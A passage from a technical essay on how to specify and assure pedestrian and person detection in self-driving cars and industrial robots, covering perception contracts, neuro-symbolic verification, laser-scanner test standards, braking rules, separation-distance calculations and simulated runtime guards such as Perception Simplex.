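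In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a standard on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Developers who follow it must derive an AI component's safety requirements from those of the vehicle, manage the data carefully, test the component, argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and plan for monitoring after release. The standard describes this process but lets developers choose the measures and limits for their own system, so it does not specify what a pedestrian detector has to achieve.

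### Using human performance as the standard

Salay and Czarnecki, who had argued that pedestrian detection has no complete specification, later helped develop requirements based on human perception. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposed that a change to an image should not affect a machine's answer if it does not affect a person's. The earlier rule F(g(I)) = F(I) requires the machine's answer F to stay the same when a change g is applied to an image I, but it sets no limit on how severe the change may be. Hu and colleagues set that limit through experiments with people.

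For frost, the derivation has five steps:

1. **Choose a task and a change.** The task is to decide whether an image contains a car, and the change is artificial frost.
2. **Measure the change.** Hu and colleagues use a score, Δv, that runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 if people cannot see the change or if the change improves the image. Otherwise Δv = 1 − VIF, where VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the visual information in the original remains.
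3. **Test people.** The researchers made 1,000 pairs of original and frosted images. They showed each image for a fifth of a second and collected answers from five people.
4. **Find the limit.** They sorted the pairs by Δv and used a statistical test to find the point at which people became less accurate than they were on the originals. For frost, this was 0.84.
5. **Write the requirement.** On frosted images with Δv up to 0.84, the machine must be at least as accurate as it is on the originals.

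The researchers repeated this for seven other changes, including blur, noise and low contrast, with about 2,000 participants in all. They also wrote a second kind of requirement, about whether the machine gives the same answer before and after the change. It needs no labels, and its limit for frost is 0.91.

They then tested ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, with added noise. Its accuracy fell by an average of 0.45 percentage points. After allowing for sampling error, they could not rule out a fall of up to about 1.5 points, so the classifier failed the requirement. A machine passes only if the data show that its accuracy has not fallen.

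A machine can meet the requirement and still be bad at the task. In a small example from Hu and colleagues, ResNet50 recognises one car in three both before and after a change in brightness, and it passes because its performance has not become worse. Developers would also need to require a minimum accuracy on the original images.

The limits also depend on the images. For frost, the limit is 0.84 on one collection and 0.61 on another with a much lower resolution, so developers would have to repeat the experiment with street scenes from their own type of camera. The human baseline may also be too low for driving, because people in the experiment saw each still picture for only a fifth of a second, whereas a driver can watch a shape for several seconds as it moves.

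A guard cannot check the requirement on the road, because Δv compares a damaged image with the original, and a car in freezing weather has only the frosted image. The requirement is also about average accuracy, so the guard could not use it to judge whether a particular answer was right. It is most useful before release, for finding conditions in which people still see well and the machine does not.

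### Making the output more cautious

Developers can also allow for a detector's small errors by adjusting its output. In 2021, Cheng, Schuster and Burton proposed enlarging the boxes that a detector draws around pedestrians. Software that uses the boxes would then keep the car away from a larger region, which should contain the whole person even if the original box did not.

The necessary enlargement depends on how accurate the boxes are. Developers often score a box by its overlap with the correct one, dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together. Suppose this score is always at least q, and the detected box has width w. The person can then extend beyond the left or right edge of the box by at most

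e = w(1/q − 1)

The worst case occurs when the correct box contains the detected box and extends beyond it on only one side. The overlap is then w/(w + e), and setting this equal to q gives the formula.

If q is 0.8, adding a quarter of the box's width to each side is enough. If q is 0.5, the system has to add the full width to each side, which triples the box's width. A box that represents 60 centimetres of road would grow to 1.8 metres, about half the width of a lane. Gauerhof and colleagues similarly limited the size of their labels because very large boxes mark free space as occupied by a pedestrian and make the system unusable.

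A guard could enlarge a box with a few lines of verified code. But it could not confirm that the detector's box overlapped the correct box by at least q, because the correct box is known only for labelled images. The rule also does nothing for a person the detector has missed, since there is no box to enlarge.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract takes a similar approach, but the permitted error depends on what the whole system can tolerate. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, consider a car whose true state is x, which includes its speed and its distance from other vehicles. The perception software, h, produces a reading that depends on x and on environmental conditions e, such as fog. A contract M gives the set of acceptable readings, M(x), for each true state. It has to satisfy two conditions:

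- **Conformance:** the reading h(x, e) is always in M(x), for every state and environment that the contract covers.
- **Correctness:** if the car is in a set of safe states R and its controller acts on any reading in M(x), the car remains in R.

For example, suppose a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour approaches a stationary vehicle and needs 28.2 metres to stop. It receives a distance reading ten times a second, and its controller brakes when the reading is 35 metres or less. The contract allows the reading to overstate the true distance by up to 5 metres, so at a true distance d the acceptable readings are

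M(d) = [0, d + 5]

Once the true distance is 30 metres or less, every acceptable reading is 35 metres or less, so the car brakes. The car travels 1.7 metres between readings, so the first of these readings arrives while the vehicle is at least 28.3 metres away. That is just enough distance, so the contract meets the correctness condition.

The hard part is showing that the camera and neural network conform to the contract, which requires that they never overstate the distance by more than 5 metres, whatever the weather. A missed vehicle breaks the contract, because the car behaves as though the distance were infinite. Checking conformance requires a record of true distances to compare with the readings, but not a definition of "vehicle" in pixels.

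On the road, the car has no such record and cannot tell whether a reading is acceptable. Miao and colleagues therefore use the contract in reverse, to work out from a reading what the true distance could be. In the example, a reading of 40 metres means the true distance is at least 35 metres. A controller designed for perfect readings can then act as though the distance were exactly 35 metres, the most dangerous possibility.

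A car corrected in this way provably stays in R if perception conforms to the contract. The true state is one of the possibilities, and the controller chooses an action that is safe for the riskiest of them. That action is also safe for the true state, provided that risk is measured so that any action safe in one state is also safe in every less risky state.

Miao and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. They combined three road layouts, six kinds of weather and three controllers, which made 54 scenarios:

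| Source of the readings | Safe scenarios out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Perfect information from the simulator | 54 |
| Learned perception | 9 |
| Learned perception with correction | 42 |

Without correction, the car was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear skies. The correction made 33 of the other 45 scenarios safe, or 73 per cent. In those 33, journeys took on average 2.8 per cent longer than with perfect information, so the car did not stay safe by crawling or stopping.

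According to Miao and colleagues, the 12 remaining failures occurred because the true state was not among the possibilities the system considered. These possibilities came from a Bayesian neural network, which produces a range of answers, rather than from a proved contract. They trained the network on 5,000 pairs of readings and true states from the simulator. On new test data, its range contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time, whereas the proof assumes that it always does.

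The choice of controller also seems to matter. The perception software was the same, but the correction made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with one controller and only 6 of 15 with another. With so few scenarios, the difference may be partly due to the particular roads and weather.

Unlike the other tests described so far, the correction runs while the car drives. But it depends on a learned estimate of how wrong perception might be, so it is not an assured guard. Engineers could replace the estimate with a fixed margin, such as the 5 metres in the example, and verify the code that applies it, but they would still need evidence that the margin was large enough.

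A contract also does not show how dangerous a system becomes when perception violates the contract. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) address this in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. For each set of conditions, they measure how often perception makes each kind of error and calculate the probability that the whole system fails. One of their examples is TaxiNet, a Boeing neural network that helps guide aircraft along taxiways. It estimated the aircraft's heading correctly for 91.25 per cent of images taken in bright light, but only 53.87 per cent of those taken in the dark.

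Separate accuracy figures for bright light and darkness matter because repeated errors are the main danger. Suppose five wrong readings in a row would take the aircraft off the taxiway, and errors are independent. The chance of five in a row is about 1 in 195,000 in bright light and 1 in 48 in the dark. If half the journeys are in the dark, the average risk is about 1 in 96. Pooling all the images would give an accuracy of about 73 per cent and a risk of 1 in 640, which greatly underestimates the danger.

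Watson and colleagues' model draws each error independently of earlier ones, with a probability that depends on the current state and lighting. If a patch of oil on the taxiway confuses the network in every image, the true risk could be much higher than the model predicts. Their method needs images with known true states, so it has to be used in the laboratory. A guard could still use its results, for example by preventing the system from operating in the dark.

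### Specifications judged by another network

A more radical answer to the lack of a definition is to put a neural network inside the specification. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, take the rule that a car must slow down when a stop sign appears. They accept that describing every possible stop sign in pixels would be extremely difficult, if not impossible. So they train a second network, g, to recognise stop signs, and use it to write a requirement for the driving network, f:

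if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

Here x is any camera image. The rule now has an exact meaning for every image, including those nobody has seen, so it has the form of a specification. A program can convert both networks into equations and search for an image that breaks the rule. If the program proves that no such image exists, the rule holds for all possible images.

Xie and colleagues trained a main network to name handwritten digits or ten types of German traffic sign, and a referee network to recognise a single digit or type of sign. A program then checked whether the main network gave the same answer whenever the referee recognised its digit or sign. The program proved this for the traffic signs. For the digits, it found a counterexample in every case except one, where it ran out of time.

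The networks were tiny. The traffic-sign classifier had 36 hidden neurons, the referee network had 15, and the images measured 16 by 16 pixels. Xie and colleagues suspect that the traffic-sign networks passed because of the low resolution. They wanted to show that existing verification tools could handle such rules, not that the method would work on a network large enough to drive a car.

The search can also produce counterexamples that look nothing like a photograph. Xie and colleagues suggest excluding these with another network that classifies whether an image resembles the training data. That makes the results more useful, but learned models then determine both what an image shows and whether the specification covers it.

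Later work has applied learned terms to systems while they run. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a pretrained network that converts each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images of similar scenes tend to have similar embeddings. An engineer supplies one or more reference images of a situation, and the monitor treats the situation as present when the current image's embedding is close enough to that of any reference image.

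In one example, the reference images show a robot's empty gripper. The monitor checks that the gripper stays empty by allowing a distance of up to 0.409 from these images. Over four images, the distance rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and then 0.427. The last value is over the limit, so the monitor raises an alert, and the gripper has in fact picked something up at that point. Engineers can combine such tests with words like "always", "eventually" and "until", for instance to require that a robot does not drop an object until it reaches a box.

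Kapoor and colleagues propose a way to set the limit on distance that restricts the number of missed events. They collect demonstrations in which the situation occurs, and record the largest distance in each one while the situation is present. With 99 demonstrations and a tolerated error of 10 per cent, they would choose the 90th smallest of these values as the limit. In a new demonstration from the same conditions, the monitor then has at least a 90 per cent chance of recognising the situation for as long as it is present. The guarantee does not extend to other conditions.

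In a simple simulated navigation task, the monitor detected 93 per cent of real events with this method, up from 83 per cent, but the share of its detections that were correct fell from 87 to 79 per cent. On recordings of real robot arms, the monitor gave the correct answer 94 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for a small general-purpose model that interprets images and text. It also identified the correct order of events in four out of five recordings.

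Kapoor and colleagues did not test the method on road vehicles. A person 50 metres away fills a small part of a camera image, so they may change the embedding less than a passing cloud. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor works only if the network gives clearly different embeddings to the situations that matter, and that people cannot yet fully interpret what the monitor's tests measure.

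### The circularity objection

A learned referee has no specification either. Xie and colleagues can prove that a car slows down whenever the referee recognises a stop sign, but not that the referee recognises every stop sign. If snow covers part of a sign and neither network recognises it, the car drives on and the rule still holds. If the referee never recognised anything, every driving network would pass. The proof establishes that the two networks agree in a certain way, but it doesn't specify what the referee should recognise as a stop sign.

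Supporters of the approach can reply that an imperfect referee can still be useful. If the two networks disagree about whether an image contains a stop sign, one of them is wrong, and in a laboratory a person can look at the image and decide which. Xie and colleagues advise training the referee on different data, and preferably giving it a different structure, so that the two networks are less likely to make the same mistakes. They also suggest that regulators or testing companies could supply standard referees.

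The benefit again depends on whether the two networks make the same errors. Suppose that, of 10,000 stop signs, the main network misses 100 and the referee misses 500. If their errors are unrelated, the referee will miss about 5 of the 100 signs that the main network misses and catch the other 95. If low sun causes errors in both networks, the referee might miss 60 and catch 40. The referee's overall accuracy is 95 per cent in both cases, so developers cannot tell from that figure alone how much protection it adds. They would have to test both networks on the same difficult images.

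This reply is more convincing for testing than for a guard. On the road, nobody can examine each disagreement before the car has to act. The car could brake whenever either network reports a hazard, but it would also brake for the false alarms of both. A safety argument that relied on the referee alone would need evidence that the referee almost never misses a hazard, and developers lacked that evidence for the main network.

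Neider has since joined a group of researchers who give learned models a more limited role. Their paper, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), recommends using large pretrained models as "constrained assistants rather than trusted oracles". Such a model might propose a specification or test scenarios, and other tools would check its output wherever someone can formally define a correct output. While the system runs, a monitor and a verified backup controller would handle unsafe behaviour, as in the Simplex architecture.

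Zheng and colleagues also want perception software that classifies an object as, for example, a pedestrian to report the evidence for the classification, the place and time it applies to, a measure of uncertainty, and the conditions in which the software is reliable. When those conditions do not hold, the software should report the classification as unknown.

A simple guard could check some of this information, but it could not confirm that the object is a person. It could use lidar to confirm that something occupies the reported position, reject a report that is too old, and slow the car if the rain is heavier than the software can handle.

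## How certified safety sensors define what they detect

Factories already use certified sensors to protect people from machines. A safety laser scanner on a driverless truck or beside a robot arm stops the machine when someone comes too close. The scanner cannot recognise a person, so its standard has to describe the task in other terms. The standard is therefore useful evidence on whether a guard can protect pedestrians without a definition of "pedestrian".

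### How a safety laser scanner works

Most scanners are simple lidars. A rotating mirror sweeps infrared pulses in a flat fan, usually parallel to the floor. An engineer programs a detection zone into the scanner, such as a half-circle with a radius of 3 metres. When reflections come from inside the zone, the scanner switches off its outputs and the machine stops. The outputs also switch off if the scanner loses power.

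The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sets the requirements for these devices in IEC 61496-3. The fourth edition, *Safety of machinery* (2025), applies to sensors that use wavelengths between 820 and 1,100 nanometres and have a minimum detectable object size of 30 to 200 millimetres. It does not address "complex classification or differentiation of the object detected". It also has no requirements or tests for outdoor use, so a certificate based on it would not cover use on a street.

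If a scanner's pulses are 0.25 degrees apart, they are about 22 millimetres apart at a distance of 5 metres, so a leg 70 millimetres thick will intercept at least three of them. But the scanner monitors only a thin slice of space, so a scanner set at ankle height will miss an arm that reaches over that slice. The standard also covers sensors with three-dimensional zones, such as cameras that measure distance at many pixels by timing the return of light.

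### Replacing the person with a test piece

These sensors are meant to detect people or parts of people, but IEC 61496-3 defines detection capability as the ability to detect specified test pieces in a specified zone. For a flat-fan scanner, the test piece is a cylinder whose diameter is the scanner's minimum detectable object size.

Acktar's *Safety Scanner calibration*, a product page from a maker of black coatings, lists figures for the test cylinder from an earlier version of the standard. The cylinder has an effective length of at least 200 millimetres and a diameter of 30 to 200 millimetres. Its surface reflects 1.6 to 2.0 per cent of the light at the scanner's wavelength. White paper reflects about 80 per cent, or roughly 40 times as much.

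The sensor must respond to a test piece anywhere in the detection zone, whether the piece is moving or still. No sensor detects the test piece every time, so the standard defines the detection zone as the region where the sensor detects it with at least a required probability. The 2025 edition changed the minimum probability for one of the two types of sensor it covers.

The probability matters most at the edge of the zone. Suppose a scanner's distance readings have a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, and a leg is exactly on the boundary. About half the readings will place the leg outside the zone. To avoid missing it, the scanner must also react to objects in a strip beyond the boundary, which the standard calls the tolerance zone. If the strip is 10 centimetres wide, or five standard deviations, and the readings are normally distributed, about one in 3.5 million will fall beyond it.

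A scanner may also wait for several readings in a row before it stops the machine, so that a speck of dust does not trigger it. If it requires five, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one falls beyond the tolerance zone rises to about 1 in 700,000. An annex to the standard relates the probability for a single reading to the probability for a run of up to 50. The drawback of the tolerance zone is that the machine may stop for someone who is still 10 centimetres outside the detection zone.

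The standard also covers sensor faults. A "type 3" sensor that completely loses its ability to detect must lock the machine out within its normal response time. If a fault only weakens detection, for instance by raising the minimum size or reflectivity the sensor can detect, it must lock the machine out within 5 seconds. A scanner can check itself by measuring a known reference object outside the monitored area on each turn of the mirror. "Type 2" sensors rely on periodic tests, and the 2025 edition allows those that test themselves frequently up to a minute, instead of 5 seconds, to detect this weakening.

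IEC 61496-3 covers more than an ASIL does because it specifies both what a working sensor must detect and how quickly the sensor must detect that it has lost that ability.

### Why one dark cylinder can stand for many people

A test with one cylinder is informative about other objects because those that are wider and more reflective should be no harder to detect. A wider object intercepts at least as many pulses as a narrower one in the same place, and an object that reflects more light returns a stronger signal. If the scanner detects a cylinder 70 millimetres wide that reflects 1.8 per cent of the light, it should also detect a leg 120 millimetres wide in trousers that reflect 10 per cent.

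The reasoning can be written as a rule. Let d be an object's width and ρ the share of light it reflects. If the scanner detects an object with width d<sub>0</sub> and reflectivity ρ<sub>0</sub> at some position, it detects every object at that position with

d ≥ d<sub>0</sub> and ρ ≥ ρ<sub>0</sub>

The rule covers clothes and people that nobody has tested, so it serves as a specification and not just a test example. It is similar to the proved bound on the height of obstacles that lidar can detect, but IEC 61496-3 also sets a minimum reflectivity, whereas the proof assumes that reflectivity is high enough.

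The rule has exceptions. A polished surface may reflect most of the light away from the scanner, and a very bright strip on a safety vest may overload the receiver. Light can also reach the scanner after bouncing off more than one surface. The standard includes tests for multiple reflections, for lamps and bright backgrounds, and for interference from a second scanner of the same design. It also refers to a separate standard for high-visibility clothing. The argument from the test piece therefore depends on how complete the list of exceptions is, but engineers can look for exceptions by studying how light behaves.

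Someone also had to decide that a dark cylinder adequately represents a person. Bloomfield and Rushby call this problem intent, and measurements make it easier to solve here. The range of human limb sizes is known, and engineers can measure clothing's reflectance. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), a guide to sensor technologies and algorithms, has tables of reflectance for skin, clothes and the whole body.

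Even so, the choice of test object can leave people out. According to IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026), a draft standard whose Slovenian title means "Safety of machinery", the IEC 61496 series deals with objects that represent parts of adults' bodies. The draft adds an annex on the height, chest depth and head size of children. A scanner can pass every test with a cylinder the size of an adult's leg and still miss a small child's leg. Engineers can easily fix this by choosing a thinner cylinder.

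### Why the argument fails for a learned classifier

Nobody has found a comparable order of difficulty for neural networks. Size and contrast affect their performance. On average, the detector Gauerhof and colleagues tested missed far fewer large figures than small ones. But a network that recognises a distant person in the dark may still miss a nearby person in good light.

*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, an April 2026 paper by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, gives several examples of people who are difficult for AI to detect. The test images show people in a production hall under three ceiling cameras. The difficult cases include someone bending down to tie a shoe and someone mostly hidden behind a box they are carrying. A laser scanner would probably have little trouble with either, since both people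 return plenty of light. Kurzidem and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the training images, most of which show people walking or standing upright.

A test designer could add a crouching mannequin, but a network that passed that test might still fail to recognise a person in a fire suit. Each new test mainly covers the images it uses and others that the network treats similarly, and engineers cannot tell in advance which other images those are. By contrast, they know that a thicker leg blocks at least as many pulses as a thinner one.

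The self-check does not work as well for learned detectors either. If a scanner still detects its reference object at the right distance and signal strength, its light source, mirror and receiver all work. Engineers could regularly show a learned detector a stored picture of a person, but this would only reveal faults such as a broken processor, not whether the detector can recognise the person now standing in front of the machine.

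### Mannequins and the US braking rule

Carmakers also test with objects that stand in for people. ISO 19206-2 describes pedestrian mannequins for testing crash-avoidance systems, including how they should look to a car's sensors. The US rule FMVSS 127, which requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and other light vehicles, uses such mannequins in its pedestrian tests. These tests in effect define a pedestrian as anything that matches the mannequin's description.

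The mannequin resembles the scanner's test cylinder, but the cylinder is deliberately harder to detect than nearly any person, while the mannequin is meant to look like a typical person. If a car stops for the mannequin, that shows it can stop for someone of similar build, clothing and posture. It is little evidence that the car would stop for a wheelchair user, and a learned system may even be responding to some feature of the mannequin that real people lack.

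The mannequin test would be more informative for a guard that checks only whether space is occupied, because a lidar that detects a child-sized mannequin should also detect a larger person in equally reflective clothes. The same test can therefore support a broader claim about one kind of sensor than about another.

The rule's tests specify a situation as well as an object. One test has a pedestrian cross the road from behind an obstruction. The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected an error in that test's description. Regulators can specify the movement, the speeds and the required result exactly, even though no exact description covers everyone who might step into a road.

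Carmakers do not yet have to comply with FMVSS 127. The final rule, issued in 2024, set a compliance deadline of 1 September 2029. In late November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) announced in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that it was moving to extend the deadline by two years. The proposed date is 1 September 2031, according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). Automatic emergency braking systems would have to intervene at speeds up to 45 miles per hour (72 km/h) when a collision with a pedestrian is likely.

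NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, justified the delay by saying the technology had not progressed as much as expected. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) that the delay is unnecessary and endangers road users. A court challenge to the rule has been on hold since February 2025, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* by the law firm Nelson Mullins. The dispute shows that even when a test is exact, people can disagree about whether ordinary cars can reliably pass it and how soon regulators should require them to.

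### How far away the machine must react

A sensor that reliably detects a leg is useful only if the machine can stop before the person reaches it. ISO 13855, whose current edition dates from 2024, gives the rule for calculating the necessary distance. In simplified form it is

S = K × T + C

Here S is the separation distance, K is the speed at which a person might approach, T is the total time from detection until the machine has stopped, and C is any extra distance the sensor's limitations require. For someone walking, K is 1.6 metres per second, the speed Kurzidem and colleagues also use. A robot arm that stops half a second after detection therefore needs a separation distance of at least 80 centimetres plus C.

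According to DGUV, the German association of statutory accident insurers, one reason for the addition is that a sensor with a three-dimensional zone may not reliably detect a body until part or all of it has entered the zone. By then the person is closer than the boundary suggests, so the engineer has to move the boundary outward.

A mobile robot also moves towards the person, so the calculation has to include its stopping distance. Suppose the robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. It stops in 1.2 seconds, after travelling 1.05 metres. In that time, the person walks 1.92 metres towards it. With a tolerance of 10 centimetres, the scanner has to monitor about 3.1 metres ahead. If the robot travels at 0.5 metres per second, this distance falls to about 1.1 metres.

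The scanner cannot distinguish people, who might walk, from pillars and pallets, so it applies the same calculation to all of them. This is often acceptable in a factory, where staff can keep pallets out of the robot's route, the robot can slow down near pillars, and a needless stop only wastes time. The drawback, as Kurzidem and colleagues note, is that robots often run much more slowly than they could.

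### The same rule on a street

A car at 50 kilometres an hour takes about 2.8 seconds to stop, assuming half a second of delay and braking at 6 metres per second squared, slightly gentler than in the earlier examples. A pedestrian can walk about 4.5 metres in that time. Near the far end of the car's 23-metre stopping distance, a guard that applied the factory rule would therefore have to react to everything within about 4.5 metres of either side of the car's path. This margin is narrower closer to the car because objects there have less time to move.

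On an ordinary street, that strip contains lamp posts, litter bins, parked cars and most of the pavement. The guard could let the car continue only if it drove slowly enough to stop before any of these objects could "walk" into its path. On the same assumptions, the highest speed depends on the gap between the car's side and the nearest object:

| Gap beside the car | Example | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
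| 0.8 m | Parked car | 0 km/h |
| 1.35 m | Lamp post near the kerb | 7 km/h |
| 2.5 m | Person on the far side of a narrow pavement | 23 km/h |
| 4.5 m | Front wall of a house | 50 km/h |

The first speed is zero because something walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 0.8 metres in the half-second before the car's brakes took effect. These figures are also optimistic because people can run. A child running at 3 metres per second would cover 8.4 metres in 2.8 seconds. The earlier allowance for objects that accelerate like vehicles is even larger, at 12 metres.

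The guard could instead treat stationary objects as fixed. The vehicle would then pass lamp posts at normal speed, but it would also pass a person waiting at the kerb at that speed. Human drivers pass people on the pavement at 50 kilometres an hour every day because they expect most of them to stay there, but they slow down for those who look likely to step out. Both judgements depend on knowing that the object is a person.

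A map could remove some of the difficulty if engineers recorded every lamp post in it and the guard ignored reflections that matched those positions. But the map would not include parked cars or bins put out that morning, and the guard would still have to detect someone leaning against a recorded post. The example is consistent with the claim that lidar can detect occupied space, but it shows that a guard for city traffic also needs to know, or assume, what the person or object in that space might do next.

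### Standards that permit classification

IEC 61496-3 excludes classification, but other IEC documents allow it. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (IEC TS 62998-1, 2019) gives general requirements for sensors that protect people. Engineers use it when product-specific standards do not cover everything they need. It allows three methods: detecting dangerous objects, detecting a body or body part as it enters a hazardous area, and classifying objects to distinguish these from others.

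This is evidence that safety engineering has a place for class claims. The document also covers outdoor conditions and can apply to public places such as metro stations. The draft mentioned earlier would replace this technical specification with a full international standard. The IEC circulated the draft on 6 February 2026, and voting closed on 1 May. It keeps classification in its scope and adds that sensors in public places may have to detect wheelchairs, walking sticks and infusion stands as well as people.

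IEC's draft still defines detection as determining "the presence and/or value of a physical property", such as an object's size or speed, and treats classification as one possible step in doing so. A manufacturer who wants to distinguish people from vehicles has to work out which physical properties separate them and within what limits. That may be possible if the sensor relies on temperature or height, but not if it relies on features that a network has learned from images, because nobody can list those as physical properties with limits.

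The draft also has a table of minimum probabilities for a sensor's decisions, so a manufacturer could try to support a class claim with error rates instead of a rule over pixels. The numerical limits described earlier take the same approach, which depends on labelled test images.

The guide to algorithms, part 3 of the same series, goes furthest towards accepting machine learning. It lists classification among the uses of algorithms in safety sensors and defines "machine learning model" and "training data". It has one flowchart for algorithms based on requirements and another for algorithms based on training data. IEC describes the document as guidance that does not set requirements for a particular design. Following the guide's process provides weaker evidence than testing a sensor with a test piece.

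### Fraunhofer's plan for detecting people

Kurzidem and colleagues give a practical reason for wanting a class claim. In their production hall, a robot arm shares the floor with workers and automated guided vehicles (AGVs), which carry goods. The arm must stop for a worker, but the researchers do not consider a collision between the arm and an AGV a safety hazard. A scanner would stop the arm for both, so the researchers want a camera system that can tell people from AGVs.

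The researchers accept that no one can write a complete specification for this, asking "what defines a human?" They treat the training data as the specification instead, although it doesn't meet Salay and Czarnecki's definition of one. To organise the data, they list the operating conditions, including lighting, dust, walking speed and how workers' bodies vary. They then repeat a cycle of collecting images, testing and correcting weaknesses. They take this cycle from the automotive standard ISO/PAS 8800 because machinery has no equivalent yet.

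Their target is Performance Level b, the second lowest of the five levels (a to e) in industrial machinery. They express it as fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. On 2,520 difficult images containing 7,532 labelled people, the detector missed 1,897, or about 25 per cent. The researchers then consider combining successive images. If misses were independent, the chance of missing the same person nine times in a row would be

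0.2518<sup>9</sup> ≈ 0.000004

This is below 0.00001, so they conclude that nine images would satisfy the requirement. They add that the calculation is valid only if the samples are statistically independent, with no systematic errors. Their examples suggest that this condition fails. A person who crouches to tie a shoe stays in nearly the same position for several seconds, so a detector that misses them once will probably miss them again.

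Another problem is that the calculation compares a probability per group of nine images with a permitted rate per hour. Suppose the camera takes ten images a second and a worker is always in view. If misses are independent, a run of at least nine would start about once every nine hours. That is about 11,000 times the permitted rate if each run counts as a dangerous failure. Allowing the system sixteen images to detect the worker would meet the target, but sixteen images take 1.6 seconds. The worker could walk about 2.6 metres in that time, so the arm would have to react from farther away.

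Kurzidem and colleagues use three cameras that view the area from different angles, which helps when a box hides someone from one of them. They also add a conventional motion detector as a fallback, in case the network misses people in unusual poses or clothing. This is a return to a simpler kind of claim, since the detector registers that something is moving but not what it is. It would also react to a moving AGV, so the system still needs a class claim to safely ignore that movement. It might also miss a worker who keeps still.

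AGVs may be easier to recognise than people because they are manufactured to known shapes, and each could carry a radio tag, one of the technologies that part 3 of IEC TS 62998 covers. The arm would then stop for anything that is not clearly an AGV. It would stop for a person whatever they were wearing, although engineers would still have to deal with someone riding on an AGV or walking close beside one. The same approach would not fully work on a street, because there are far too many kinds of harmless object there.

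### Which claims have a safety rating

Several new sensors have ratings for protecting people in three dimensions. Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* describes the safeVisionary2, a PL c certified camera from the German company SICK that monitors a volume of space by timing the return of light. New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety* reports a higher rating, SIL 2 and PL d, for an ultrasonic sensor. Both monitor a volume rather than a flat slice of space, but they still protect people by detecting that something is there.

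The safety claims for products that use learned recognition are different. LUIS's *The world's first safe AI camera* advertises a vehicle camera that distinguishes people from other obstacles and warns the driver. The page calls the camera's communication with the vehicle "functionally safe" but gives no SIL or PL for recognising people. A rated connection can ensure that a warning reaches the driver's display, but it does not make the network more likely to produce one. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT*, a related project on person detection for robots, describes its system as a prototype.

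A brief search in December 2026 found no learned detector with a SIL or PL rating for classifying an object as a person. A less publicised product may have one, and the IEC documents don't rule it out. But the ratings that manufacturers advertise are for detecting objects in a zone, even when they present the product as protection for people.

The demand for class claims comes largely from false alarms. *Enhanced driving safety with AI camera for person detection*, by the sensor manufacturer ifm, describes a system for construction machines that can tell a person from a pile of earth. The company considers false alarms almost unavoidable with conventional 3D sensors and expects this system to virtually eliminate them. But an AI camera can prevent a needless stop only if it can overrule the simpler sensor that detected the object. The simpler sensor then no longer protects a worker whom the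 camera mistakes for a pile of earth.

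## Simulated driving with guards that check only for obstacles

In a simulator, researchers can repeat the same drive with and without a guard, and count the collisions the guard prevents and the needless stops it causes. They can also make the learned system fail on purpose, which would be dangerous on a road. The main experiments on guards that check only for obstacles come from a group at the University of Illinois, which also proved the lidar detection bound described earlier.

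### Perception Simplex

In Perception Simplex, Bansal and colleagues run their lidar guard alongside Apollo 5.0, a complete driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Whenever either system updates its list of objects, the guard takes three steps:

1. It lists the obstacles that Depth Clustering has found in the lidar data.
2. It checks whether Apollo's own list covers each of them. If so, it leaves that obstacle to Apollo.
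3. If Apollo's list lacks an obstacle, the guard works out whether the car could hit it before stopping. If so, it brakes.

The second step avoids needless stops for objects that Apollo is already handling, but it also reduces the guard's protection. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. The guard brakes if Apollo misses the deer, but releases the brakes once Apollo detects it, even if the car then hits the deer. They defend this because hitting the deer may be better than hitting another vehicle, and the guard has no way to compare the two. The guard therefore protects against missed detections, but not against a decision to drive into something Apollo has detected. This means it does not satisfy the whole requirement by itself, which a guard must do under ASIL decomposition.

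In the simulation, the car drove towards a stationary vehicle at one of eight speeds, from 5 to 40 metres per second, starting 10 to 100 metres away. The researchers compared three arrangements: Apollo alone, full braking from the start, and the guard with an injected fault. To inject the fault, they removed the stationary vehicle from the list that Apollo sends to the guard. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 2,400 runs.

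Three of the eight speeds were below the calculated safe limit of 17.71 metres per second. At those speeds, the guard did as well as immediate full braking, though even full braking cannot prevent every collision. At 15 metres per second, the car needs 15 metres to stop, so it cannot stop in time for a vehicle 10 metres away.

Above the limit, the car crashed more often with the guard than with immediate full braking, but some runs still ended in a safe stop. Bansal and colleagues attribute these safe stops partly to false alarms, which made the car brake early, and partly to Apollo's own commands, which slowed the car when the vehicle ahead was far away. False alarms can improve the guard's results in this test because there is always an obstacle ahead.

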